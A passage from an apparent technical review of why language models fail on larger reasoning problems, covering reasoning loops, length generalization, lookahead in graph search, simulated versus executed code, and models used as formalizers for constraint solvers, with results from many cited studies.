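Most of these studies vary difficulty or temperature rather than problem size. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) varied size, using Countdown problems with three to eight numbers. As the problems grew, strict loops fell from 13% of failed attempts to 2%, so they occurred in at most 2% of all attempts at the largest problems. In 57% to 68% of failures, the reasoning looked sound but contained a mistake, such as an arithmetic slip or a number used twice. In another 30% to 40%, the model kept proposing new combinations without stopping, and some of these traces may have been repetitive in substance.

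Loops are much more common among the failures of small distilled models. Wolf and colleagues looked at failed AIME traces and counted how many repeatedly resumed from a point that the model had already found to be wrong:

| Parameters of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always taking the most likely token | 83% | 52% | 44% |
| With random sampling | 48% | 38% | 28% |

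With random sampling, which is how people normally run these models, most failures at all three sizes contained no loop. Loops also appeared in only a small minority of the failures in Guo and colleagues' state-tracking tasks.

A loop in a failed trace may also be a symptom of the failure. Duan and colleagues found that statement loops usually start when the model is already stuck. They could often end a loop by inserting an instruction to conclude, but they measured whether the model finished its reasoning, not whether its answer was right. In the letter-pairing problem, random sampling let OpenThinker3-1.5B escape its loop, but 49 of its 50 continuations still lacked the insight needed to solve the problem.

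In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) tested how particular kinds of error affect a model's accuracy on grid puzzles, such as connecting numbered islands with bridges. They took the beginning of a correct solution, inserted one kind of error, and had the model continue. Committing early to a wrong path and forgetting a rule each lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on two of the puzzles. Repeating the same reasoning had no measurable effect, although it was one of the most common patterns in the models' own traces. This result applies to limited repetition, after which the model can still move on. In an endless loop, the model reaches its output limit without giving an answer.

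## Training on short problems and being tested on long ones

A model that loops or loses track of the state is carrying out a procedure incorrectly. It may also have learned a procedure that works only at the problem sizes it was trained on. Length generalization is the ability to solve longer or larger problems than those in training. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), transformers rarely generalize reliably to much larger problems, even when researchers tune the training carefully.

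Consider a network of one-way links in which two branches leave the start and only one leads to the goal. The model has to choose the right branch. If the goal was never more than two links away in training, the model may have learned to search the whole network, or it may have learned to look two links ahead and guess if the goal isn't there. Both methods give the right answer on every training example, so the training scores can't tell them apart. They only differ on larger networks:

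| Links to the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looks two links ahead, then guesses | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Full search with a 1% risk of error per link | 99% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 61% |

Accuracy with the shortcut drops to chance just past the trained size, while accumulated errors lower accuracy gradually from the first link. The two patterns are rarely this distinct in real results, because a shortcut that fails on only some of the larger problems also produces a gradual decline.

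### Early evidence from multiplication and blocks

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication, logic grid puzzles, and a task of choosing numbers from a list to get the largest total without choosing any two neighbours. For multiplication, they used about 1.8 million examples, which included most of the possible problems up to a set size. The model was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training on worked solutions instead of bare answers didn't fix this, and neither did continuing to train on multiplication long after accuracy had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for bare answers and $40,000 for worked solutions.

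To find out why, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a diagram of steps and counted how often each fragment had appeared in the training data. Fragments from correct answers had appeared much more often than fragments from wrong ones. They conclude that the model matches familiar fragments instead of applying a general method. This is only a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier. Better evidence comes from multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size the model had not trained on. Of its correct answers, 82.3% had at least one mistake in the working, so the model can't have reached those answers just by following its written steps.

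The study also supports the explanation based on accumulated errors. Mistakes carried forward from earlier steps were usually more common than new ones.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, put the short examples in the prompt instead of the training data. They used a very easy version of Blocks World, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The examples had 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems had 3 to 20. A prompt written for this kind of problem raised GPT-4's accuracy from 3.8% to 59.3% across all sizes, but accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples.

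They argue that accumulated errors can't explain a similar decline in arithmetic. The expressions they used, such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), never produce an intermediate result of more than one digit, so there are only 118 possible steps. Five models got all 118 right, yet GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions. But testing each step on its own doesn't check whether a model can find the right pair of numbers or copy the rest of the expression correctly, and mistakes in either could accumulate.

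On one task, the method did carry over to much longer problems. GPT-4 Turbo had to keep track of a single fact, whether a coin was heads or tails. It made no mistakes on problems of up to four steps, and its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 steps.

### What later models changed

Newer models can solve much larger problems than these early models could. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right in Dziri and colleagues' tests, while DeepSeek-R1 was always right on numbers of up to six digits in Marjanović and colleagues' tests. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of Blocks World problems with three to five blocks.

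In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new planning problems of eight kinds, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks. The language models they tested could not use tools, and a program checked the models' plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 234, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none. In Blocks World, Gemini often used the simple method of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks.

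This disproves the claim that language models can't plan, but it doesn't show that they generalize to larger problems than they trained on. The companies don't publish their training data, so we can't tell whether Gemini learned a general method from small problems or trained on large ones.

### How far ahead a model has to look

The number of blocks or links is also a poor measure of how hard it is to choose the next step. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, therefore use a measure called lookahead, which is the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to settle the next step. Breadth-first search explores everything one link from the start, then everything two links away, and so on. Here is a small network with the start at 5 and the goal at 6:

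```
5 → 3 → 6
5 → 4 → 1
2 → 3
```

The first round reaches 3 and 4, but neither is the goal, so the next step is still undecided. The second round reaches the goal, 6, from 3, and reaches 1 from 4. The next step is therefore 3, and the lookahead is 2. If both branches were 100 links long, with the goal at the end of one, the lookahead would be 100. A single chain of any length has a lookahead of 1 because there is only one way to go.

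Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, used this measure to test reasoning models on much harder networks. o3-mini had scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96% on the hard problems in an older collection, but those networks are so densely linked that their average lookahead is below 2. The new problems had lookaheads of 2 to 800 and 2 to 16 branches at the start, with ten problems for each combination.

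In one version, the model received a shuffled list of links and had to write out the whole path. In the other, each link became a sentence with invented words, such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack", and the model only had to give the next step of a proof.

On the path task, R1 and o3-mini stayed accurate at much larger lookaheads than models without reasoning training, but their accuracy dropped at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches, eventually reaching zero. On the proof task, their accuracy fell sharply at lookaheads of about 16 to 32. With two or four branches, it then levelled off near one half or one quarter, respectively, which is what guessing would give. The models rarely reached their token limits.

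Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that reasoning models don't generalize beyond the complexity typical of their training data. But they acknowledge that they don't know what the models trained on, and accumulated errors could produce a similar drop in accuracy. If each link carried a 1% risk of error, only 13% of 200-link paths would be correct.

Their other results suggest that the models have trouble looking up links. Accuracy also fell on long single chains, which require no search, but every model was nearly perfect when the prompt listed the chain's links in order. Both versions took the same number of steps, so the difficulty must have come from finding each link in a shuffled list. The researchers also read 20 traces in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path connected two points. In 15 of them, it had overlooked a link partway along the path, much as QwQ overlooked numbers in Two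 Sum.

Most real networks are well within the range these models can handle. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured the lookahead between pairs of points in several large networks. About 99% of pairs had a lookahead of 100 or less, both in a network of encyclopedia facts and in a combined set of 24 others. For written mathematical proofs, they counted lines, and the median was 16 and the 75th percentile was 32. Accuracy on the proof task collapsed in this range, but the comparison is only a rough guide because a line of a written proof is not the same as a round of search.

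### Broad problems and deep problems

Researchers have to control the training data to test length generalization properly. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which joins simple claims using "and", "or" and "if … then". Each statement came with a formal record of the search for a proof, including dead ends. The researchers fine-tuned one set of models to write out this record before classifying the statement as true or false, and another to classify it directly. They trained both sets only on statements whose records were no longer than the median, then tested them on statements with longer records.

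The title compares a round loaf with a long, thin one. A broad collection contains many different statements of a given size, and a deep one requires many steps per statement. These are the results for the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model tested on each collection:

| Statements | Shape | Direct answer | With a trace | Trace gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | Broad, shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
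| Only "if … then" | Broad, shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Whether a list contains an item | Narrow, deep | 100% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Fitting pigeons into holes | Narrow, deepest | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Traces improved results on the broad collections but worsened them on the deep ones. Both kinds of model did well on new statements of the lengths they were trained on, so the failures came from moving to longer statements.

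The gap on "if … then" statements is large partly because 99% of the statements were true in training but only 14% were true in the test. When Tong and colleagues weighted true and false statements equally, the advantage of traces shrank from about 42 percentage points to between 8 and 11. On the pigeon problems, direct answers still did much better than traces after the same correction.

Nearly half of the pigeon traces reached the 32,000-token context limit without an answer. Of those that finished, about 72% were right, still below the 83.4% for direct answers. Failing to finish therefore explains most of the gap, but probably not all.

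In the Kempner Institute's summary of *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), Tong and Çakar suggest that long traces dilute the information needed for the answer. They base this on a much simpler task, in which a one-layer transformer decided whether two symbols belonged to the same chain. To handle chains twice as long, the network had to be about twice as wide when it answered directly, but about four times as wide when it listed the chain first. The full paper is more cautious and says that the language models may fail for a different reason, since so many of their traces never ended.

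The models could also reach right answers without writing correct proofs. In a separate check of 100 "if … then" statements, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the right answer to 59, but only 23 of its traces were correct throughout. These models learned by copying fixed proof searches, so the results may not carry over to models that develop their own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

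### Unfamiliar length or accumulated errors?

If a model simply makes errors at a fixed rate, it should matter little whether its training steps come singly or in chains. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested this with five simple operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing or rotating them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on separate steps, on chains of three, or on a mixture of three- and five-step chains. The total number of training steps was about 5,000 each time. The figures in brackets are the error rates per step that would give each score if every step carried the same risk:

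| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 92% (2.8%) | 63% (8.8%) | 36% (13.5%) | 22% (15.4%) |
| Three-step chains | 99% (0.2%) | 96% (0.9%) | 89% (1.7%) | 79% (2.5%) |
| Three- and five-step chains | 100% (0%) | 98% (0.4%) | 94% (0.9%) | 90% (1.1%) |

In every row, the implied error rate rises as the chains get longer, so a constant rate doesn't fit. Training on longer chains cut the implied rate on nine-step problems from 15.4% to 1.1%, without extra training steps. This is strong evidence that unfamiliar length makes individual steps less reliable. This may be partly because the trace lists the operations still to be done, and a model trained on single steps has never seen a list of several. The strings may also get longer over a chain, since one operation duplicates symbols, and this could make later steps harder for any model.

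Liang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error, with separate terms for the two causes. The error on the whole task is at most a constant multiple of a sum that includes the errors on steps like those in training and the difference between those steps and the ones in the test. A model can therefore be almost perfect on its training steps and still fail on a long problem.

Errors building up in a trace can't explain the failures Saparov and colleagues found, because their small transformers named the next step directly. A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger. The same kind of model trained on lookaheads of up to 20 was nearly perfect over the whole range, so the architecture did not cause the limit at 14. But longer training examples don't always solve the problem. Models had more trouble learning to search larger graphs, even when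 they had more parameters or wrote out the search, and Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning hardly improved accuracy beyond 20 swaps.

Another test is to make problems less familiar without making them larger. When researchers disguised the names in the small Blocks World problems, o1-preview's score fell from 97.8% to 52.8%. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in their planning problems with random strings. The number of problems solved fell from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, and from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The plans needed as many steps as before, so length can't explain these drops, although strange names may make an error more likely at each step.

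Gemini's small loss suggests that the newest models depend much less on familiar wording. It recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the random names, which may have helped. But on the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total. This test changes only the names. Stechly and colleagues changed a rule, asking GPT-4 Turbo to join the last vowels of a series of words instead of the last letters. Its accuracy fell from 51% to 27%, though finding the last vowel is also slightly harder.

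Researchers can also make the whole problem longer while keeping each piece of reasoning at a familiar length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* includes Sudoku experiments that split the model's reasoning into segments linked by summaries. The segments were about as long in testing as in training, and the model generalized well even though the total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude. This fits the idea that unfamiliar length makes reasoning worse. However, a summary also removes old values and abandoned attempts from view, so the good result may have the same cause as the improvement Meyerson and colleagues got by using a separate model call for each Tower of Hanoi move.

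## Handing the work to code or a solver

Fresh calls and summaries shorten the text a model works from, but the model still carries out every step itself. It can instead write a program and let a computer carry out the steps. In Lawsen's test, models easily wrote a program that prints the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi. On Guo and colleagues' list-swapping task, models with tools scored 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% for written reasoning.

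Comparisons like these change two things at once, because the model writes code instead of prose and a computer carries out the steps instead of the model. If prose is a poor way to write down exact work, a model should also do better when it works through a program itself, without running it. If the problem is that the model makes mistakes carrying out the steps, only running the program should help.

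### One program, two ways to run it

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two effects by adding a condition in between. (This is a different group from the one that wrote *Boule or Baguette?*.) An invented problem shows how it works. Start with 7, multiply by 3, keep only the last two digits, and do this 20 times. A model reasoning in prose might begin:

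> 7 × 3 is 21. 21 × 3 is 63. 63 × 3 is 189, so I keep 89.

A model could also write this program:

```
x = 7
for i in range(20):
    x = (3 * x) % 100
print(x)
```

In the middle condition, the model writes the program and then simulates it, which means working out in words what the program would do:

> On the first pass, x becomes 21. On the second, it becomes 63. On the third, 189 leaves 89.

In the last condition, Python runs the same program. If the problem asks for 2,000 repetitions instead of 20, only one number in the program changes, but both kinds of written working become 100 times longer.

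Simulated and executed code use the same program, so any difference between their scores must come from execution. The model itself carries out both the prose reasoning and the simulated code, so a difference between those scores would come from how it wrote down its method. Because the model still simulates the code in words, the experiment tests whether writing the method as code helps, but not whether a more compact notation for the running values would help.

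Tong and colleagues used 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting, string matching, shortest paths and scheduling. They gave each problem three times to six models: Codestral, Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Average accuracy was 17.21% for prose, 17.37% for simulated code and 48.84% for executed code. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between prose and simulated code runs from −0.30 to +0.61 percentage points, so writing the method as code helped very little, if at all. Running the code added between 29 and 34 points.

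The researchers made the problems larger by adding digits in arithmetic, enlarging the table in dynamic programming (which builds up a solution from smaller subproblems), or adding constraints in optimisation. As the problems grew, accuracy fell in both conditions where the model did the steps itself, but held up much better when Python did them.

#### How often the simulation went wrong

The paired results also show how well the models simulated their own programs. Python got the right answer in 48.84% of cases. The simulation got it wrong in 33.08% of cases where Python was right, so both were right in 15.76%. The simulation was right and Python wrong in 1.61%. The models therefore reached the right answer in only about a third of the cases where their own program was correct. They may have found some of those answers without following the program, so they probably simulated even fewer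 programs faithfully.

When the program was wrong, the model still reached the right answer about 3% of the time. Tong and colleagues put the two effects into a formula for the advantage of running the code:

```
advantage = P(program right) × P(simulation wrong, if program right)
            - P(program wrong) × P(simulation right, if program wrong)

          = 0.488 × 0.677 - 0.512 × 0.031
          = 0.315
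```

A model that simulates a program can notice and work around a bug, which Python can't do. The formula shows that this benefit was small compared with the harm from errors the models made while simulating.

#### Weak points in the comparison

The low scores make it harder to compare prose with simulated code. If a model fails nearly every problem either way, the two scores will be close whatever the effect of the wording. The results by type of task show where this happened:

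| Type of task | Tasks | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic arithmetic | 3 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Binary search | 1 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Selection and string matching | 4 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Tasks whose standard method takes about *n*² steps | 16 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| NP-hard problems | 6 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Scheduling, sorting, convex hulls and others | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

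The last row is odd, because models that can write programs for 70% of the NP-hard problems can surely write one that sorts a list. The benchmark probably required the sorting answers in a format that the models didn't use. This would lower all three averages, but it wouldn't create a gap between them. The arithmetic tasks are better evidence that prose and simulated code are equally good, because the scores there were well above zero and still only about one point apart.

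The models are also modest by current standards, and four of the six are not reasoning models. Each had to give its working and answer in a single response, so it could not revise its program after an error. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models could carry out a simple sum over hundreds or thousands of steps, so a strong one might simulate code much better.

Tong and colleagues tried two stronger models on a sample of 350 problems:

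| Model | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 149 of 350 (43%) | 145 of 350 (41%) | 175 of 324 (54%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 174 of 330 (53%) | 116 of 158 (73%) | 107 of 138 (78%) |

GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern as before, but running the code helps much less. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 leave out more than half of the problems in both code conditions, presumably because the researchers' software couldn't read the responses. On the remaining problems, writing code seems to help a lot even when it isn't run. But if the missing responses count as failures, the scores are 50% for prose, 33% for simulated code and 31% for executed code. The Opus results therefore don't show whether code or prose works better.

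The paper also contains a mathematical argument that code is never a worse way to represent a method than prose. It rests on the assumption that prose has the same useful content as code, plus variation in wording that carries no information about the answer. The conclusion follows easily from this assumption, but the assumption is the point in dispute.

In a further experiment, the researchers translated the models' programs into prose and added either this translation or the model's original prose reasoning to the question. Across the models, the two versions gave similar accuracy. In a closer test with Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy was 33% with the question alone, 56% with the original reasoning, and 42% to 50% with translations, depending on how many examples the translator had seen. The original reasoning probably helped more because it contained values the model had already worked out,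 while a program only describes how to get them.

### Earlier evidence from word problems

Simulated code did far worse than prose in *PAL* (2022), an early paper on having models write programs as their reasoning. OpenAI's Codex solved 65.6% of a set of school word problems by reasoning in prose and 72.0% when Python ran its programs, but only 23.2% when it had to state the result of its own program. The examples in the prompt went straight from the program to the answer, so Codex probably wrote down no intermediate values. Tong and colleagues asked for the simulation in words, which let their models write those values down. This difference may explain why simulated code matched prose in their experiment.

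*PAL* also describes a test that replaced one number in each word problem with a random number of up to seven digits, leaving the rest unchanged. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to just over 20% with reasoning in prose, but only from 72% to about 61% with executed programs. The researchers then compared Codex's prose for 25 problems before and after the change. In 16 of them, the reasoning was almost word for word the same and only the arithmetic went wrong, which makes these fairly clear cases of failed execution.

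On questions about a row of coloured objects, the accuracy of prose reasoning became unstable and fell as the row got longer, while executed programs stayed close to 100%. But when the researchers removed the programs' comments and replaced variable names such as "stress_ball_idx" with random characters, the programs became less accurate than prose reasoning. Variable names don't affect how Python runs a program, so they must have helped the model write the right one.

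A model can also alternate between prose and code, running code whenever it needs a result. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, gave this ability to four ordinary models and compared each with a matching reasoning model. Three of the four did better than their counterparts on average over eight tasks, and they used tokens 10% to 81% more efficiently. But the ordinary models also learned from a few training problems, so running code may not explain the whole gain.

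### Translating a problem instead of solving it

Running a program helps only if the program is correct, and about half the programs in Tong and colleagues' main test were not. In 70% of the failures they classified, the program ran normally but returned a wrong answer. The rest were syntax errors, crashes and timeouts. Once Python handles the execution, most of the remaining difficulty is in turning the problem into a correct program.

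A language model that translates a problem into a program is called a formalizer. The program either searches for the answer itself or passes the rules to a solver such as Z3. For a large search problem, translating the description should be easier than searching for the answer in words, because the description grows much more slowly than the number of candidate answers, as in the seating puzzle.

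*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested this expectation on calendar scheduling, trip planning, planning a day of meetings with friends, and logic grid puzzles. On 100 problems of each kind, it compared formalizing with having the same model solve the problem directly. When formalizing, the model wrote either ordinary Python or code for the Z3 solver, and could revise its program up to five times if it crashed or found no solution. Four of the six models tested were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5), and the other two were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B.

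Formalizing did worse than direct solving in 12 of 16 comparisons for reasoning models and in 4 of 8 for the other two models. (That makes 16 of 24, although the paper's abstract gives 15.) Every model did worse as a formalizer on trip planning, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did better as formalizers on meeting planning. Counting wins and losses also gives a two-point gap the same weight as a forty-point gap, and with 100 problems per domain, a small gap could be due to chance. The results therefore contradict the earlier view that formalizing is reliably better than direct solving, but they don't establish that it is generally worse.

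The effect of problem size is stronger evidence against the expectation. The researchers grouped the problems by number of constraints, leaving out calendar scheduling because it was too easy. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the Python formalizers scored less than half as well on the most constrained fifth of problems as on the least constrained fifth, even with revisions. Scores for direct solving fell in much the same way.

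#### Wrong rules

To find out why, Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 examples from Qwen3 and GPT-5 by hand. The most common fault was a wrongly stated constraint in the program, which accounted for 95% of Qwen3's semantic errors. In one case, the model treated a start time as an end time. Missing constraints and search mistakes were much less common.

A solver can't detect this kind of mistake unless it makes the rules contradict each other. In that case the solver finds no solution, and the model gets another try. If the wrong rules are consistent, the solver returns an answer to a different problem. Revision fixed most crashes and most cases where the program found no plan, but it had no effect on wrong plans, because the model got no signal that they were wrong.

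Translation errors can also build up as the number of rules grows. A model that states each rule correctly 98% of the time would get every rule right in 82% of problems with ten rules and 55% of problems with thirty. The solver carries out the search perfectly, but the model still has to translate the rules one by one. Amonkar and colleagues did not measure the error rate per rule, so this is only one possible explanation for the decline.

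Some rules also can't be copied from the problem because it doesn't state them. One of the trip planning problems reads, in part, "You plan to visit 3 European cities for 7 days in total", and asks for 4 days in Madrid, 3 in Dublin and 2 in Tallinn. Those stays add up to nine days. They fit into seven only if a day on which you fly counts as a day in both cities, so that you are in Madrid on days 1 to 4, Dublin on days 4 to 6 and Tallinn on days 6 and 7. A person or model working out the route by hand would soon notice the mismatch, but a program that counts each day once will find no solution.

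#### When translation does scale

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, got much better results from formalizers on 200 Blocks World problems with 5 to 100 blocks. The descriptions were long but simple. Statements such as "block 8 is on top of block 35" each correspond to one line of PDDL, a language for describing planning problems to a conventional planning program. The researchers also supplied the rules of Blocks World in PDDL, so the model had to translate only the starting position and the goal.

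Blocks World shows how large the difference between translation and search can be. With 100 blocks, a translation needs only some of the 9,900 possible statements that one block is on another, while the blocks can be arranged in more than 10^157 ways. When the models planned directly, all three scored 20% or less by 30 blocks. As a formalizer, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks.

This score counts correct translations rather than finished plans, because the planning program often ran out of time or crashed on the larger problems. The researchers compared each translation with a correct one and counted an exact match as a success. Direct planning can also work better than it did here. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, solved many Blocks World problems in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, which went up to 477 blocks.

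The weakest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, stayed above 70% as a formalizer up to 80 blocks but dropped to 30% at 100. It left out some facts and invented others. When it was given one sentence at a time and asked to write one line of PDDL for each, its score at 100 blocks rose to 100%. It could translate every sentence, so the drop came from handling them all in one response. MAKER solved Tower of Hanoi in a similar way, by using a separate model call for each move.

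The result is less impressive when the description doesn't spell out every fact. Jiang and colleagues point out that people often describe large problems briefly. One sentence can put every second block of 10,000 into the same stack, but the PDDL version takes thousands of lines. They wrote 270 such problems in four domains, and ordinary formalizers often did worse as the PDDL grew, even though the description stayed about the same length. In one domain, where the task is to make sandwiches and serve them to children, Gemini 3 Flash correctly translated 80% of the problems with 300 children but couldn't complete any with 1,000.

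The remedy was to have the model write a Python program that generated the PDDL, so a short loop could replace thousands of lines. The strongest models then handled problems of every size in the main test, and their token use barely changed as the problems grew. A weaker model improved but still made mistakes in the loops, such as sending children to the wrong tables.

These studies suggest that formalizing scales well when the model doesn't have to write out many rules and each rule is easy to translate. Amonkar and colleagues' scheduling problems have fewer facts than a 100-block puzzle, but more of them need interpreting. The models and prompts also differ between the studies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

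### Solving the problem before writing the program

A program can look like code and still contain reasoning in prose. *Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that asked how many large objects in a picture met two conditions. In its program, the model set two counters to zero, reasoned about the picture in comments, and then set the counters to 2 and 1. Python added them and printed 3, but the right answer was 1. Python did only the final addition, and the values it was given were already wrong.

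More than half of the programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote for algorithmic tasks had an answer written into them like this. A comparison of prose with code can therefore end up measuring reasoning in prose on both sides. Stein and colleagues' method checks each program for such faults and asks the model to revise it, which cut the number of faulty programs by 65.1%. Accuracy rose too, but the method also chose between code and ordinary reasoning for each problem, so the checks may not explain the whole gain. Code helped considerably on algorithmic tasks and slightly hurt performance on others, such as understanding emotions, where there is little to compute.

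Reasoning models can also work out the answer in their traces before they start writing the program. In *Solver-Like Behavior* (November 2026), Amonkar and colleagues measured how often this happens in 2,000 responses from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B to problems in calendar scheduling, meeting planning, logic grids and Blocks World. Most prompts told the model to write a program that solves the problem instead of solving it in prose. Another language model labelled each paragraph of the traces by whether it assigned, tested or ruled out possible values. Its labels agreed with a person's on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

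The models solved at least part of the problem in writing in 85% of the traces, which took up 24% of all their reasoning tokens. In 77% of traces, they wrote out a complete answer. The program then usually recomputed the answer from scratch, so the written search was mostly wasted.

On meeting planning, the written search grew from an average of 3,873 tokens for the smallest third of problems to 10,971 for the largest third, while accuracy fell from 70% to 51%. The written search may cause the failures, but larger problems are also harder to translate, which could lower accuracy by itself.

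To remove the effect of difficulty, the researchers compared different responses to the same problem, adjusting for model and programming language. The amount of solving in a trace had no detectable relationship with accuracy: an extra 1,000 tokens was associated with 0.5 percentage points higher accuracy, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to +1.3. Traces with no solving were less often followed by a correct program, mainly because more of those programs crashed. Working through an example may help a model write code that runs, but other differences between the traces could also explain this.

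#### Programs that inherit an answer

The written search can do harm when the program relies on it. About 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of their answer from that search. Some printed the whole answer, some fixed a few of the choices in advance, and some searched in an order that led straight to the answer the model had already found.

Amonkar and colleagues looked at what happened when the answer in the trace was wrong:

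| What the program did | Programs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Printed the answer from the trace | 19 | 0% |
| Fixed some choices from the trace | 13 | 8% |
| Searched independently | 84 | 32% |

Independent programs did better because they could override a mistake in the trace. However, 37 of the 84 printed the same wrong answer as the trace without copying it. In those cases, the model had probably misunderstood the problem and built the same misunderstanding into the program, an error that correct execution can't fix.

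When the answer in the trace was right, programs of every kind were correct at least 93% of the time, so checking only the final output can't distinguish a program that searches from one that prints a remembered answer.

### Hiding the values

Asking the models not to solve the problem in prose had little effect. When Amonkar and colleagues added a warning with an example of what to avoid, the share of the trace spent on solving fell by about a quarter, but accuracy stayed the same. They also put five problems into one prompt, hoping the model would design one method for all of them. This shortened the reasoning, but the share spent on solving stayed about the same, and accuracy fell by about six points.

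A third approach made the search almost impossible by replacing the names, places, times and durations in the problem with placeholders. A sentence such as "Ann is free from 9:00 to 10:30, and the meeting lasts 30 minutes" would become "Person1 is free from T4 to T2, and the meeting lasts D1." The numbering was random, so the model couldn't guess from the labels that T4 came before T2. The model had to write a program using the placeholders, and the program received the real values only when it ran.

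Tests of hiding the values used Qwen and GPT-OSS on calendar scheduling and meeting planning, where the values are easy to separate from the rules. The text written to solve each problem fell from an average of 2,820 tokens to 78, a 97% drop. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +5.9, so hiding the values did no measurable harm and may have helped.

The largest gain was in meeting planning with Python programs, where GPT-OSS's accuracy rose from 66% to 82%. For 13 of the 28 problems it got right only with the values hidden, its original program had taken part of its answer from the reasoning trace. Without the values, the model had no answer to pass on. Hiding them didn't always shorten the total reasoning. Qwen wrote 54% more, and the longest traces that the researchers read were mostly about possible problems with values it couldn't see, such as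 a meeting that ends at midnight.

This experiment shows that a model doesn't need to search in prose to write a correct program for these problems. It is much weaker evidence about why prose reasoning fails when the model has to give the answer itself, because the score here depended on the program. Searching in prose was wasteful, but on problems of this size it usually led to the right answer. Among the complete answers in the original traces that the researchers could check, 2% of DeepSeek's, 11% of Qwen's and 13% of GPT-OSS's were wrong.

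With the values hidden, the models still reasoned in words about the rules and the design of the program. If reasoning in words were the main obstacle, that reasoning should have suffered too. The results fit better with Tong and colleagues' finding that models can often describe a method correctly but fail to carry it out. But the accuracy figures combine problems of all sizes, so they can't show whether a formalizer that never sees the values would lose accuracy more slowly as problems grow.
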